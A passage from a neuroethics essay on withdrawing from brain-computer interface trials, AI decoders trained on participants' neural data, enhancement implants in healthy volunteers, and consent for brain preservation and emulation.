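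An independent panel would support this process and could include a neurosurgeon or neurologist, a rehabilitation specialist, a psychologist, an ethicist, an engineer and someone from outside the research team. The estimate is three or four extra reviews over several years, which seems modest compared with the quarterly psychological assessments already done in Collinger's study. But six people are a lot to assemble for one participant, and a hospital with two BCI participants may struggle to find them.

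Arbaugh's experience suggests a gap in the schedule. He gained good control of a cursor within weeks and then lost that control. He would have been delighted at the first milestone conversation, and a device failure would not clearly trigger any of the later ones. Zhao and Lin allow extra reviews when circumstances call for them, but the basic schedule should include a review after a serious failure. At that point a participant most needs to know whether the company will repair the device, replace it or end the study, and may also be too upset to decide quickly.

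Zhao and Lin suggest using two questionnaires to help assess how far a device has become part of someone's life, one on the psychological effects of assistive devices and one on satisfaction with them. But someone can be very satisfied with a wheelchair without regarding it as part of herself, or depend on a BCI that she finds exhausting. The scores could help start a conversation, but a board should not use them as a threshold for keeping an implant.

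The panel can protect a participant's decision by checking that she understands her options and is free from pressure. It starts to replace her decision with its own if it judges whether her attachment to the device is deep enough. Zhao and Lin intend the panel to advise, but they also want the ethics board to consider changing the trial's plan "in the participant's best interests" when she disagrees with it, so their proposal leaves room for both roles.

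Asking participants again suits the cases of Arbaugh and the Dutch patient better than a fixed rule in favour of the earlier or the later self. It allows the first consent to authorise the surgery, gives a competent person the final decision on removal, and reserves advance directives for people who can no longer answer. But asking again makes no difference unless the sponsor has to act on the answer. If a participant says in year three that she wants to keep her implant and the protocol contains no money for it, the panel can only record her answer.

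### Brain recordings and the decoders trained on them

Even after a participant has had all the hardware removed, the study keeps the data it has already collected from her. Under the FDA's 2008 guidance on participants who withdraw, a consent form may not offer to delete those data. This is because people who are doing badly are more likely to leave a trial, so deleting their data could make a harmful device look safe.

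The guidance also separates stopping treatment from stopping follow-up. Researchers need a departing participant's consent to keep collecting information about her health, and they may ask her for it. If she refuses, they may not search her medical records for more, but they can still use the data they already have and consult public records such as death registers. Under article 62 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, withdrawal similarly does not affect the use of data that researchers obtained with consent beforehand.

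These rules make sense for a depression score or a record of an infection, but BCI recordings can also be used to train AI models. Neuralink gathered signals from its participants for over two years, and Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that the total has passed 50,000 hours. Much of this data had gone unused because nobody had labelled it with what the person was trying to do. In October 2026 the company described training AI models on it. The resulting decoders worked for weeks without recalibration and set a company record for cursor-control speed.

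Engineers train this kind of decoder in two stages. First, a model learns patterns from large amounts of unlabelled brain activity, usually by predicting parts of a recording that the engineers have hidden. Then the engineers adapt it to one person, who tries to follow a moving cursor so that the software can match her signals to her intentions. The model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, store what it learned in the first stage. If the company later deletes one participant's recordings, the weights do not change, and other people's implants continue to use what the model learned from those recordings.

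Removing her influence is possible but expensive. The surest method is to retrain the model without her recordings, which is possible only if the company has tracked whose data went where. Quicker methods, which researchers call machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of her influence. If 30 people contributed equally to the 50,000 hours, each would have provided nearly 1,700 hours, or about 3% of the total. Arbaugh, who has had his implant the longest, has probably contributed much more. If removing his data made the decoder worse, it would work less well for other paralysed people.

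A company has a fair argument for keeping a model it has already trained, but a weaker one for training new models on a former participant's recordings. The FDA's retention rule exists to protect the integrity of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, and a sponsor could satisfy it by storing the recordings for the regulator while leaving them out of future training. The rule doesn't require this separation, but doesn't seem to prevent it either. Consent forms could offer the separation as a choice and tell participants that the company can't easily remove what a model has already learned. Both suggestions are inferences from the rule's purpose.

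Participants have few other legal tools. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms as well as data, including a photo app's face-recognition models in 2021, but it did so because the companies had obtained or kept the data improperly. That reason would not usually apply to a trial with a valid consent form. California and Colorado added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but both laws exempt information from clinical trials.

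The commercial value of the recordings makes this harder to treat as a technicality. Precision Neuroscience, a New York company, has built an atlas of the nervous system from 70 patients, using a thin film of electrodes that is simple to remove and that the FDA has cleared for up to 30 days in the body. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), an investors' article, says of the business, "The atlas is the asset. The implant is just the distribution channel." A sponsor with this view may want to keep its participants' data far longer than it wants to look after their implants.

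In The Debrief's *Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink’s First Brain Interface Recipient, Reflects on Neurotechnology*, Arbaugh says that he doesn't feel he owns his data. He supposed that to stop sharing it, he would have to leave the study and "take the rest of my neural data and keep it to myself". He is right, and leaving would protect only future recordings. He could also lose the use of the cursor unless Neuralink agreed to keep supporting him without receiving his data.

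## Enhancement experiments in healthy volunteers

Neuralink plans eventually to put its implant into healthy people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported in May 2026 that the company's president, DJ Seo, wants an "otherwise healthy person" to have one by 2030. When the company had tested its electrodes only in animals, Seo was already telling Innovators Under 35 that augmentation would obviously follow medical use.

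As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a brain-implant trial in healthy people. Seo's date is a target with no public protocol. The FDA's permission covers only research on severe neurological conditions. Neuralink lists trials for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and a planned trial for people with severe vision impairment.

The first healthy person to use a brain implant may not be in a trial. If the FDA approves an implant for people with ALS, American doctors will generally be free to use it off-label, meaning for other purposes. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a literature review, lists off-label enhancement without adequate safety studies among the field's problems. A private patient who paid for such an operation would have it without a research protocol or an ethics board, as most psychosurgery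 patients did in the 1970s.

Medical trials may also produce enhancement. Musk has said that Neuralink's implant for blind people could eventually give them "perhaps superhuman vision". According to Vance, Noland Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg as much as anything else about the trial.

### Companies that want to avoid surgery

Most of the other companies with plans for healthy users don't want to open the skull. The best funded, Merge Labs, plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Its founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that it has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. In its launch statement, the company says it aims to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience" (quoted in Chowdhry (2026), *Merge Labs*). Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD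 Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* reports that it will start with medical uses and move to consumer products later.

Constantin reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound interface that needs no surgery. Another start-up, Aleph, has imaged the blood vessels of a living brain through the intact skull. Aleph argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound could cover much more of it. But imaging blood vessels is still far from decoding thoughts, and blood flow changes more slowly than neurons fire.

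Volunteers may be unable to leave an experiment even if it involves no surgery. They can take off a headband, but *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the startup, Subsense, wants people to inhale nanoparticles. An ethics board would need to know how the particles leave the body. It would have to ask the same about Merge Labs' molecules, especially if they involved adding genes to neurons, since surgeons can remove an electrode more easily than a gene.

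### Phil Kennedy's operation in Belize

Phil Kennedy, a neurologist near Atlanta, was healthy when he had electrodes put in his own brain for research. He had earlier given implants to several paralysed people, including a Vietnam veteran who learned to move a cursor. He next wanted to decode speech, but the FDA withdrew its permission. According to the medical magazine Proto (2017), the agency wanted evidence that the implants were safe and sterile, which Kennedy couldn't provide because a supplier would not release the information. He had also run out of funding.

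In 2014, aged 67, Kennedy went to Belize and paid a surgeon, whom he had trained, to operate on him. The operation took 12 hours. His blood pressure rose sharply, his brain swelled, and he woke up unable to speak or move. He recovered and returned about four months later for a second operation to put the radio electronics under his scalp. There was room to connect only three of the eight pairs of wires.

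Kennedy then recorded his brain activity while he said short sounds aloud and again while he said them silently. He had hoped to keep the device indefinitely, but the wound wouldn't heal, and within months surgeons in Georgia had to remove the electronics. He had completed three of the seven goals on his whiteboard, according to Chapman (2016) in *This Atlanta Neuroscientist Traveled to Belize and Cut Into His Own Brain*.

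Published accounts disagree about whether the electrodes are still in his head. Proto reports that the surgeons removed them too, while Chapman, who interviewed him at his office, writes that they will always be there. Chapman's version is more likely. Each electrode is a tiny glass cone containing substances that make nerve fibres grow into it. The ingrown fibres keep the recordings stable for years, but pulling the cone out would presumably tear them. If accounts conflict this much in one of the field's best-known cases, a less famous volunteer who needs an MRI scan in 2045 could be in real difficulty.

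*Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (Ganesh, Cervantes and Kennedy, 2022) reports that in this experiment, software identified the sounds Kennedy was saying silently with 96.4% accuracy. Accuracy was only 50.7% for a paralysed man who could not speak. The paper suggests that the difference arose because the man was paralysed and his electrodes were in a different area. Results from a healthy brain may therefore be a poor guide to how well a speech device will work for the people who need one.

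A committee in Belize approved Kennedy's surgery. So did a committee at his company, Neural Signals, with a Georgia Tech professor as chair, but Kennedy owned 98% of the company. By leaving the country he avoided the FDA, and nobody independent of him in the United States had to agree that the risk was worth taking. American law doesn't clearly ban self-experiments, though many ethics boards refuse to let investigators take part in their own studies. Rebecca Dresser, the law professor who disagreed with Dworkin about Margo, told Proto that the usual protections should still apply to self-experiments.

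Kennedy's view was "I can do what I want in my own brain." The neuroethicist Judy Illes called this kind of self-experiment "irresponsible". His consent is hard to fault, because hardly anyone knew more about the device, but no one had the standing to stop him. He was the participant, the investigator and the owner of the company, so withdrawing would have ended his own research programme.

### Risk and benefit without an illness

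American ethics boards weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it should produce and the benefits to participants, "if any", so a study can be acceptable even if it does nothing for the people in it. In a trial like Ellen's, the chance of relief from severe depression counts for a great deal, but when the volunteers are healthy, the knowledge has to justify nearly all of the risk. A board might give some weight to the prospect of a better memory, but early participants would have little reason to expect one, and the FDA does not treat payment as a benefit.

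The best long-term safety figures come from the BrainGate trial of people with paralysis. According to *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, 14 people lived with the implants for a total of 12,203 days. Six of their device-related problems were serious, about one for every five and a half years of use. None left a participant permanently more disabled.

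That is encouraging for someone who can't move or speak, but it should reassure a healthy volunteer much less. Even if the true rate of permanent harm were as high as 19%, there would be no cases among 14 people about one time in twenty. The participants were also already paralysed, and their electrodes were in the part of the brain that controls movement. A small bleed there might not make much difference to someone who can't use their hands, but it could end the career of a healthy violinist or surgeon.

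Stimulating implants raise the same worry. *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* reports that 61% of the researchers interviewed saw significant safety problems. One said of operating on a healthy person that "you could really wreck them or kill them". A board also cannot assume that safety data from patients apply to healthy volunteers. *Cognitive Enhancement* makes this point about drugs, whose risks are known from people taking them as treatment. Healthy people may use them differently and for longer.

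In other ways a healthy volunteer is better placed to consent. She hasn't spent ten years trying treatments that failed. *Mind the gap* notes that people may expect a BCI trial to help them even when it is only meant to test whether the device works, and someone with nothing to cure is less likely to make that mistake. She can also say no and go back to a good life, which Arbaugh and Ellen could not.

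Payment can still distort her judgment, and fame may too. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* counts more than 24 media interviews with Arbaugh in the three months after his surgery. An ambitious volunteer might find such attention harder to turn down than a fee.

### Other research that offers volunteers only risk

Ethics boards routinely approve risky studies of healthy people. In a phase I drug trial, researchers give healthy volunteers rising doses to find out what the body will tolerate. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* points out that these trials set out to cause some harm, because their purpose is to measure side effects. Most of the harm is mild and brief, but some has been severe. In London in 2006, six men suffered multiple organ failure after their first dose of an experimental antibody. In infection studies,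 doctors deliberately give volunteers malaria, influenza or, in 2021, Covid-19.

These precedents make it hard to argue that research without benefit is wrong in itself. In all of them, most of the risk is over within days or weeks, and a volunteer who leaves has no hardware left in their body. The Dutch study that planned to put electrodes in paraplegic volunteers for five days fits this pattern, but an implant meant to stay in for years does not.

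A board should also ask whether researchers could learn the same thing from someone who already needs electrodes. Surgeons often place them in the brains of people with epilepsy for a week or two to find where seizures start, and many of these patients volunteer for experiments during that time. In one such study, Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues (2018) stimulated the brains of 25 patients when software predicted that they were about to fail to store a word. Their chance of recalling the word rose by about 15%. An epileptic brain may respond differently from a healthy one, and results from a hospital bed may not hold at work. But researchers can use such studies to answer the early questions about enhancement without any extra surgery, and until they have, the case for operating on healthy people is weak.

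### The freedom to alter one's own brain

Kennedy's remark about his own brain has a respectable philosophical counterpart in the idea of "cognitive liberty". Wrye Sententia, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, argued that people should be free to decide what happens in their own minds, including whether to alter them as well as how to protect them. The legal scholar Nita Farahany develops the idea in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) as a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. In her view, it includes a right to use neurotechnology, for enhancement as well as treatment, and a right to keep others from using it on us.

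Morphological freedom is the equivalent for the body. The philosopher Max More introduced the term in the 1990s, and Anders Sandberg defended it in a 2001 essay as a right to modify one's body or to leave it alone. He derives it from the rights to life and to pursue happiness in one's own way. If the state may not forbid tattoos, cosmetic surgery or mountaineering, it needs a special reason to forbid an implant. Sandberg thinks the right protects people who refuse modification as well as those who want it, because letting others decide which bodies are acceptable threatens both groups.

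These arguments work well against a law that would punish Kennedy, but they are weaker as reasons why an ethics board must approve a trial. Sandberg describes morphological freedom as a negative right, meaning that others may not interfere but needn't help. A volunteer needs help from a surgeon, a hospital and a sponsor, all of whom have duties of their own.

A more practical argument for allowing some trials is that if supervised research is impossible, determined people can go abroad or wait for off-label surgery, and nobody will collect the results properly. Kennedy's case partly supports this, because the FDA's refusal didn't prevent his operation. But as far as anyone knows, hardly any healthy people have followed him in the 12 years since, so the refusals may be preventing most such operations.

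### The case for restriction

Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), wanted regulators to separate therapy from enhancement and restrict enhancement, mainly because it could alter the human nature on which equal rights depend. A board considering ten volunteers doesn't need to decide whether he is right, because the argument that the experiment could cause irreversible harm is simpler and, for now, stronger. Laura Specker Sullivan, a neuroethicist who was fairly sympathetic to Kennedy, told Chapman that this type of research on healthy people is "really not ethical in terms of risk". Her objection is to the risk of the surgery, so it would weaken if the surgery became safer.

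Pressure from employers and rivals would get worse as the technology improved. In 2004 Martha Farah and colleagues observed in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* that competing against enhanced colleagues is enough to pressure people into enhancement, even if nobody orders it. They thought a ban would also be coercive, because it would protect some people from feeling left behind by denying others a safe means of improving themselves. In 2008 the bioethicist Jacob Appel proposed a middle course, modeled on American genetic discrimination law, that would let adults enhance themselves but forbid employers and insurers to discriminate against those who don't.

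An American ethics board can do little about competition between workers. Under the rules, it should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. It can consider whether a volunteer's employer is pressuring her, but probably not whether a successful trial would make life harder for everyone who stays unenhanced, which is a question for legislators.

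The third worry is dependence on one supplier, which Kouvas and colleagues documented among patients whose manufacturers failed. *Ethical Governance Strategies* also mentions the risk of people relying too heavily on enhancements. A healthy person whose supplier went bankrupt would be left with a defunct implant in her head, as the cluster-headache patients were, though without their pain. An insurer would have even less reason to pay for its removal.

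### UNESCO and China

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation advises against using neurotechnology for non-therapeutic purposes in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, but it does not ask governments to ban enhancement for adults. It also warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent. These workplace provisions directly address the worries about employers, but the recommendation isn't binding.

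China's position is more openly favourable. The ethics guidelines that its science ministry published in February 2024 allow limited research on BCIs for non-medical purposes, such as regulating attention, sleep and memory, provided the research is strictly regulated and has a clear benefit. A board could therefore consider an enhancement trial on its merits, but the benefit requirement would protect volunteers very little if a gain in an employer's output were enough to meet it.

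### A job that depends on an implant

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher who left OpenAI for the start-up Conduit, imagines using such a device at work one morning in 2027. She puts on a headband and looks over some charts. Software detects that the labels confuse her, and an AI agent rewrites them before she has typed a word. She calls the scene optimistic, and she has an interest in the product, but something similar could plausibly be the first enhancement an employer would pay for.

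Suppose that Ruben, a 34-year-old software engineer, joins a trial of an implant that does this with electrodes. He can supervise five AI agents at once before surgery and 20 a year later. His employer, which isn't the sponsor, promotes him and raises his salary from $120,000 to $180,000. In the third year he decides to quit because he sleeps badly and can no longer always tell whether he meant to send an instruction or just had a passing thought. He phones the investigator to withdraw, as Ellen did, and the sponsor turns the device off that afternoon.

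On Monday he can't do his job. The consent rule doesn't help, because he was never entitled to a post that needs 20 agents. Disability law may not help either, because he is as able as most people without the implant and would struggle to show that he has a disability. He can't easily go back to his old job, because someone else has it and he has hardly written any code himself for three years. He also can't switch to another maker's device if the AI agents work only with signals from his current one. Bashkansky expects AI companies to train their models directly on her company's encoded signals by 2030, which would tie users to a supplier in this way.

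A sponsor can't guarantee anyone's career, and nobody would owe Ruben anything if he had simply tired of the work. But he may now keep an implant he doesn't want because he needs the salary to pay his mortgage, and an ethics board that checked only whether he could withdraw would count him as a willing participant.

Arbaugh also found work through his implant, and losing it would hurt him far more than it would hurt Ruben. But Arbaugh needed a computer interface before his trial, whereas Ruben came to need one because of his trial and the promotion that followed. The designers of Ruben's trial could have prevented that need.

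### What would have let Ruben leave

The surest protection would have been to try the headband first. The Nuremberg Code requires that an experiment yield results "unprocurable by other methods", and a rule to try reversible methods first can be inferred from that principle. Researchers would have to show that a removable device couldn't answer their question before they operated on a healthy person. The rule would slow research that depends on single neurons, which Kennedy's electrodes could record and a headband can't. Adults who understood the risk and wanted the implant now would also have to wait.

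The trial could also have started with short sessions and included regular periods with the device off, perhaps one week in every eight. Ruben would have kept up his old skills and noticed early how much he was coming to rely on the implant. This too is an inference from the cases in which doctors switched a stimulator off to learn what a patient wanted. The researchers would lose an eighth of their recordings, but they could compare the same person with and without the device. They would also need a baseline measurement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* gives one for a man with ALS, who communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters before he relied on his implant. The weeks off would restrict volunteers' liberty, and some would hate them, so a board should tell volunteers about those weeks before they join.

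Ruben would also need money to leave. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, like Hansson, hold that a medical trial shouldn't start unless it can pay for removal, and there is even less excuse for an enhancement trial that can't. It is harder to say whether the sponsor should also cover lost earnings, which no source discussed here proposes. Removal was assumed earlier to cost $15,000, and making up the gap between Ruben's two salaries for one year would cost another $60,000. A sponsor with 20 such volunteers would have to set aside $1.5 million. That would keep some small companies and university teams out of the field, which would lose their results. A limited promise, such as six months of the salary difference plus retraining, seems a reasonable compromise.

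Someone independent should have been asking him how it was going. Zhao and Lin want independent reviewers for BCI patients, and the American armed forces have a closer precedent. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* notes that research on service personnel carries special protections because of the military's history of abusive experiments. Under Defense Department rules, superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision to join a study, and an ombudsman unconnected to the research attends group recruitment sessions for riskier studies. One inference from both models is that each civilian volunteer should have a similar advocate. The advocate should be able to speak to the ethics board but not overrule a competent volunteer, because that would take away some of the freedom the arrangement is meant to protect. The sponsor would have to pay the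 advocate through the board or the hospital, so that it couldn't dismiss one who caused trouble.

The last safeguard concerns employers. Appel's proposal would protect a colleague of Ruben's who refused an implant, and it could easily be extended to people who have one and give it up. A board could go further and, for the length of a trial, bar employers from recruiting volunteers, paying for their surgery, seeing their brain data or giving them a job that can't be done without the device. These conditions are inferences, partly from UNESCO's warning about monitoring at work. They would have kept Ruben in his old post and made him turn down a $60,000 rise, which he might well have resented. They would also prevent researchers from learning how the implant performs in a job built around it, which is what investors and employers most want to know. And they wouldn't protect people who work for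 themselves, such as Kennedy, who owned the company whose research depended on his implant.

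## Brain preservation and emulation: consent that may be impossible to withdraw

Ruben could quit his trial with a phone call, even if leaving cost him a third of his salary. A person who has their brain preserved in the hope of later emulation can withdraw only before the procedure starts. After that they can't make any decisions, perhaps for centuries. If someone eventually runs an emulation, people will disagree about whether it is the person who consented. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, so the ethics rests on philosophy and on comparisons with implants, assisted dying and organ donation.

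### Fly brains in simulated bodies

The most publicised emulation so far is of a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced in March that his San Francisco start-up, Eon Systems, had built it. Eon used a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, which other scientists had made from a dead fly. Its software treats each of roughly 140,000 neurons as a simple unit that fires when its incoming signals add up to enough. The output steers a fly's body in a physics simulation. Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so his team could not trace the neurons that move it, and that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories. He still called it "a real uploaded animal" and said Eon was working to give it a rich environment in case it has experiences.

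Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model merely switched on. With a body like that, even random signals can look like the behaviour of a fly. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

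Neuroscientists at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body and trained the software linking the two until the fly walked. A reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm model may have helped produce the walking. Even so, a simulated fly that walks is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it.

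Better evidence came in October from *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a simulation based on a map of another fly's brain and nerve cord, without training it. Fixed rules turned smells into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps. The simulated fly found 95% of the odour sources hidden behind walls. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the same number of connections for each neuron, it found only 18%, so the wiring must contain a good deal of information about behaviour.

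The same model made mistakes that would matter much more in a model of a person. A smell activated 68% of the cells in a centre for learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the activity continued after the smell was gone. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to cut the strength of one class of connection to 15% of its original value. Nobody knows whether a human emulation would experience a comparable fault, or what that would be like.

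*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map to date, which was published in September and is also of a fruit fly. Scientists have modelled only parts of the mouse brain, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, and the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

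Schons, a doctor who led a large study of the field, thinks the first human emulation could run by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also puts a working digital twin of the human brain about 20 years away. Stanford has announced a project to build one from data it will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

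Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will need to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have any particular person's memories, so it would not benefit someone who had paid to be preserved.

### Why a detailed scan destroys the brain

The connections between neurons are far too fine for any scanner to image through the skull. Researchers instead cut dead brain tissue into ultra-thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Each point in the image covers about ten nanometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Software then joins the images into a three-dimensional map. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells it to up to 20 times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. Both methods alter the brain too much for anyone to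 put it back.

Emulation also requires data on how the neurons fire, which researchers can record only while the brain is alive. The most complete recording so far covers about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes. Future researchers might learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry, and emulating anyone preserved today would depend on that.

### What preservation organisations offer

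In *Nectome*, Harms estimates that the two largest cryonics organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people in some 50 years. They replace much of the body's water with chemicals that limit ice, then cool the body to very low temperatures. Other organisations use fixatives related to formaldehyde, which bind proteins in place. Fixation preserves fine structure well, but no known technique can revive fixed cells, so scanning and emulation are the most obvious route to revival.

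Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists fixation of a brain at $45,000. Nectome, a start-up in Oregon, charges $250,000 to preserve the whole body. Its founder helped develop a method that preserved a pig's brain in fine detail, but the company had not yet used its procedure on a client when Harms visited in March 2026. Harms is a cryonics enthusiast who bought two preservations from Nectome at a discount.

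These organisations disagree about how soon after death they must start. Without oxygen, the brain's small blood vessels swell and clot, and the chemicals can't get through. In an abstract republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers report that they had to start within about 14 minutes of a pig's heart stopping. Sparks thinks it may achieve adequate preservation 24 to 48 hours after death, but warns that the science isn't settled. Forty-eight hours is about 200 times the limit found in pigs, so a customer can't know which service, if either, preserves what matters. In 2018 MIT ended a research contract connected with Nectome. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome the 100 fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) reports MIT's view that nobody could yet tell whether any method was good enough.

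### A survey of 334 physicians

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the connections between neurons. The physicians estimated the chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality survived for revival to be technologically possible one day. Their median estimate was 25.5%.

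The figure assumes an excellent preservation, which few people have received. It also leaves out whether the storage will last, whether anyone will develop the technology, and whether they will use it on this person, so it doesn't estimate a customer's chance of waking up. The article compares it with the 22% of people given resuscitation outside hospital who reach a ward alive, but that percentage comes from counting survivors, while the physicians had no results to base theirs on.

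The survey also asked physicians about patients who have chosen an assisted death and want preservation. When asked whether it should be legal to begin preservation after the patient has taken the lethal drug and lost consciousness, but while the heart is still beating, 44.3% said yes, 28.8% said no, and about 27% took neither side. The article's discussion rounds the supporters up to "around half". Support was much higher, at 68%, for starting after a declaration of death. As far as the authors know, no country permits starting before then.

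The physicians were not a random sample, although the researchers set quotas for each specialty. They belonged to Sermo, an online network, and chose to take a survey whose title mentioned preservation, for $28 or $43. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave it better odds. Knowledge may make people more confident, or enthusiasts may read more about it.

The authors have a stake in the subject. Andrew McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon and has written about preservation as a bridge to future medicine. Emil Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation and founded the preservation company Tomorrow.bio. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University in Australia, wrote a book on why we should abolish death. They published the wording of their questions, so readers can judge it. Tomorrow.bio is less careful in its marketing, and cites the survey on its home page as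 showing "a relevant chance" that revival will work.

### Organ donation as the means of death

A 2026 dispute about organ donors raised much the same question about the beating heart. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from someone who has died, but organs deteriorate while doctors wait for the heart to stop. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the bioethicist Robert Truog, the critical care doctor Carter Winberg and colleagues proposed an exception for countries that allow euthanasia. A patient whom doctors had approved for euthanasia could choose to die by having their organs removed.

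Truog defended the idea in NPR's *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (Stein, 2026), saying "this is something the patients have chosen for themselves". Critics told Stein that the practice might later spread to assisted suicide and even to hospice patients. The University of Washington's *‘Death by organ donation’ idea is nonviable, ethicist says* objects that the practice contradicts long-held ethical standards.

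Both proposals would let doctors start an irreversible procedure on a living patient who has asked to die. The case for donation is stronger in one respect, because transplants work and would save other people's lives. Preservation might benefit only the patient, and only if several unproven assumptions turn out to be true.

The cause of death also differs. In the physicians' survey, the patient has already taken a lethal drug, so starting early doesn't take away any realistic chance to change their mind. In organ donation, the surgery itself would kill the patient. A preservation company could ask for the same arrangement as in organ donation, with an anaesthetic in place of the lethal drug, and its procedure would then cause the death.

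Hope of revival through preservation could also become a reason for choosing to die. The donation proposal is for people who want euthanasia anyway, but Harms imagines a family that stops paying for treatment because preservation seems more hopeful. He also estimates that three-quarters of Americans could qualify for an assisted death if they were willing to "shop around for pessimistic doctors". Someone who gives up six good months for a supposed 25.5% chance of revival has made a serious mistake if that estimate is too high, even if they signed every form correctly.

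### Before the procedure

Suppose Ines, who is 71 and has terminal cancer, signs up for preservation after an assisted death in Oregon. Two doctors must agree that she has less than six months to live, and she normally has to ask more than once over about two weeks. She mixes and drinks the medicine herself. Until she drinks it, she can withdraw from everything by putting the cup down, losing at most some money. Within minutes of drinking it she falls asleep, and after that nobody can ask her anything.

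Ines would be agreeing to several different things. She might want preservation for brain research but not an emulation, or want to wait for a way of repairing her own body. Nectome plans to interview clients about some of these choices, including whether to accept emulation if it comes first, whether to be among the first to try it, and whether they want cremation if the world becomes dangerous. Harms mentions no question about how many copies anyone may run or who could switch one off. Since these issues could arise later, a careful consent process would presumably ask about them too.

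Sparks has a separate form for next of kin, so Ines's relatives could also have her brain preserved even if she never asked for it. Storing a relative's brain may be no worse than burying it, but running an emulation of someone who never agreed to one is much harder to justify.

In "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014), Anders Sandberg, who defended morphological freedom and now advises Eon, thought that volunteering for a destructive scan while alive would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of failure, because nobody could guarantee that a person would exist afterwards. Scanning after death would be legally simpler, since the law would treat the brain much like a donated body. But he warned that the resulting emulation might legally belong to the institution that ran it.

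### Between preservation and emulation

Once Ines is in storage, she cannot withdraw, and other people can withdraw her only by having her remains cremated or buried, which would permanently end her chance of revival. Keeping her in storage by mistake is easier to correct. It would therefore be sensible to require clear evidence of her wishes before destroying the brain, such as an instruction to cremate her if nobody has been revived by 2200.

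A more likely danger is that people stop paying. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how the Cryonics Society of California relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration. Most families stopped after a year or two. The society then closed and its clients thawed, except for James Bedford, who was preserved in 1967 and is still frozen. Nectome plans to transfer its clients to a separate non-profit, with an endowment for each person of about 100 times the yearly cost of storage. Harms puts each endowment at around $30,000. This would protect Ines better than monthly payments from her grandchildren, though the non-profit will also need honest trustees for a very long time.

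Before a brain is scanned, honouring a request for destruction would mean destroying one frozen brain. The scan destroys that brain and produces a set of files, so anyone honouring a later request would have to find and erase every copy. The size of the raw images would make them hard to steal at first. Schons cites an estimate of 500 petabytes for a mouse brain, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons. But the finished model could be much smaller. He thinks a human emulation using the simplest neuron models would need 1 to 3 petabytes, which a large company could copy easily.

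Starting the emulation should therefore need a decision separate from permission to store or scan. This is an inference from the separate consent that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues want for removing an implant. Ines could decide in advance or name someone to decide for her. She can't know what the technology will be like, and an early version might restore her without half her memories. An independent committee could at least check that the conditions she set have been met.

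### Once an emulation runs

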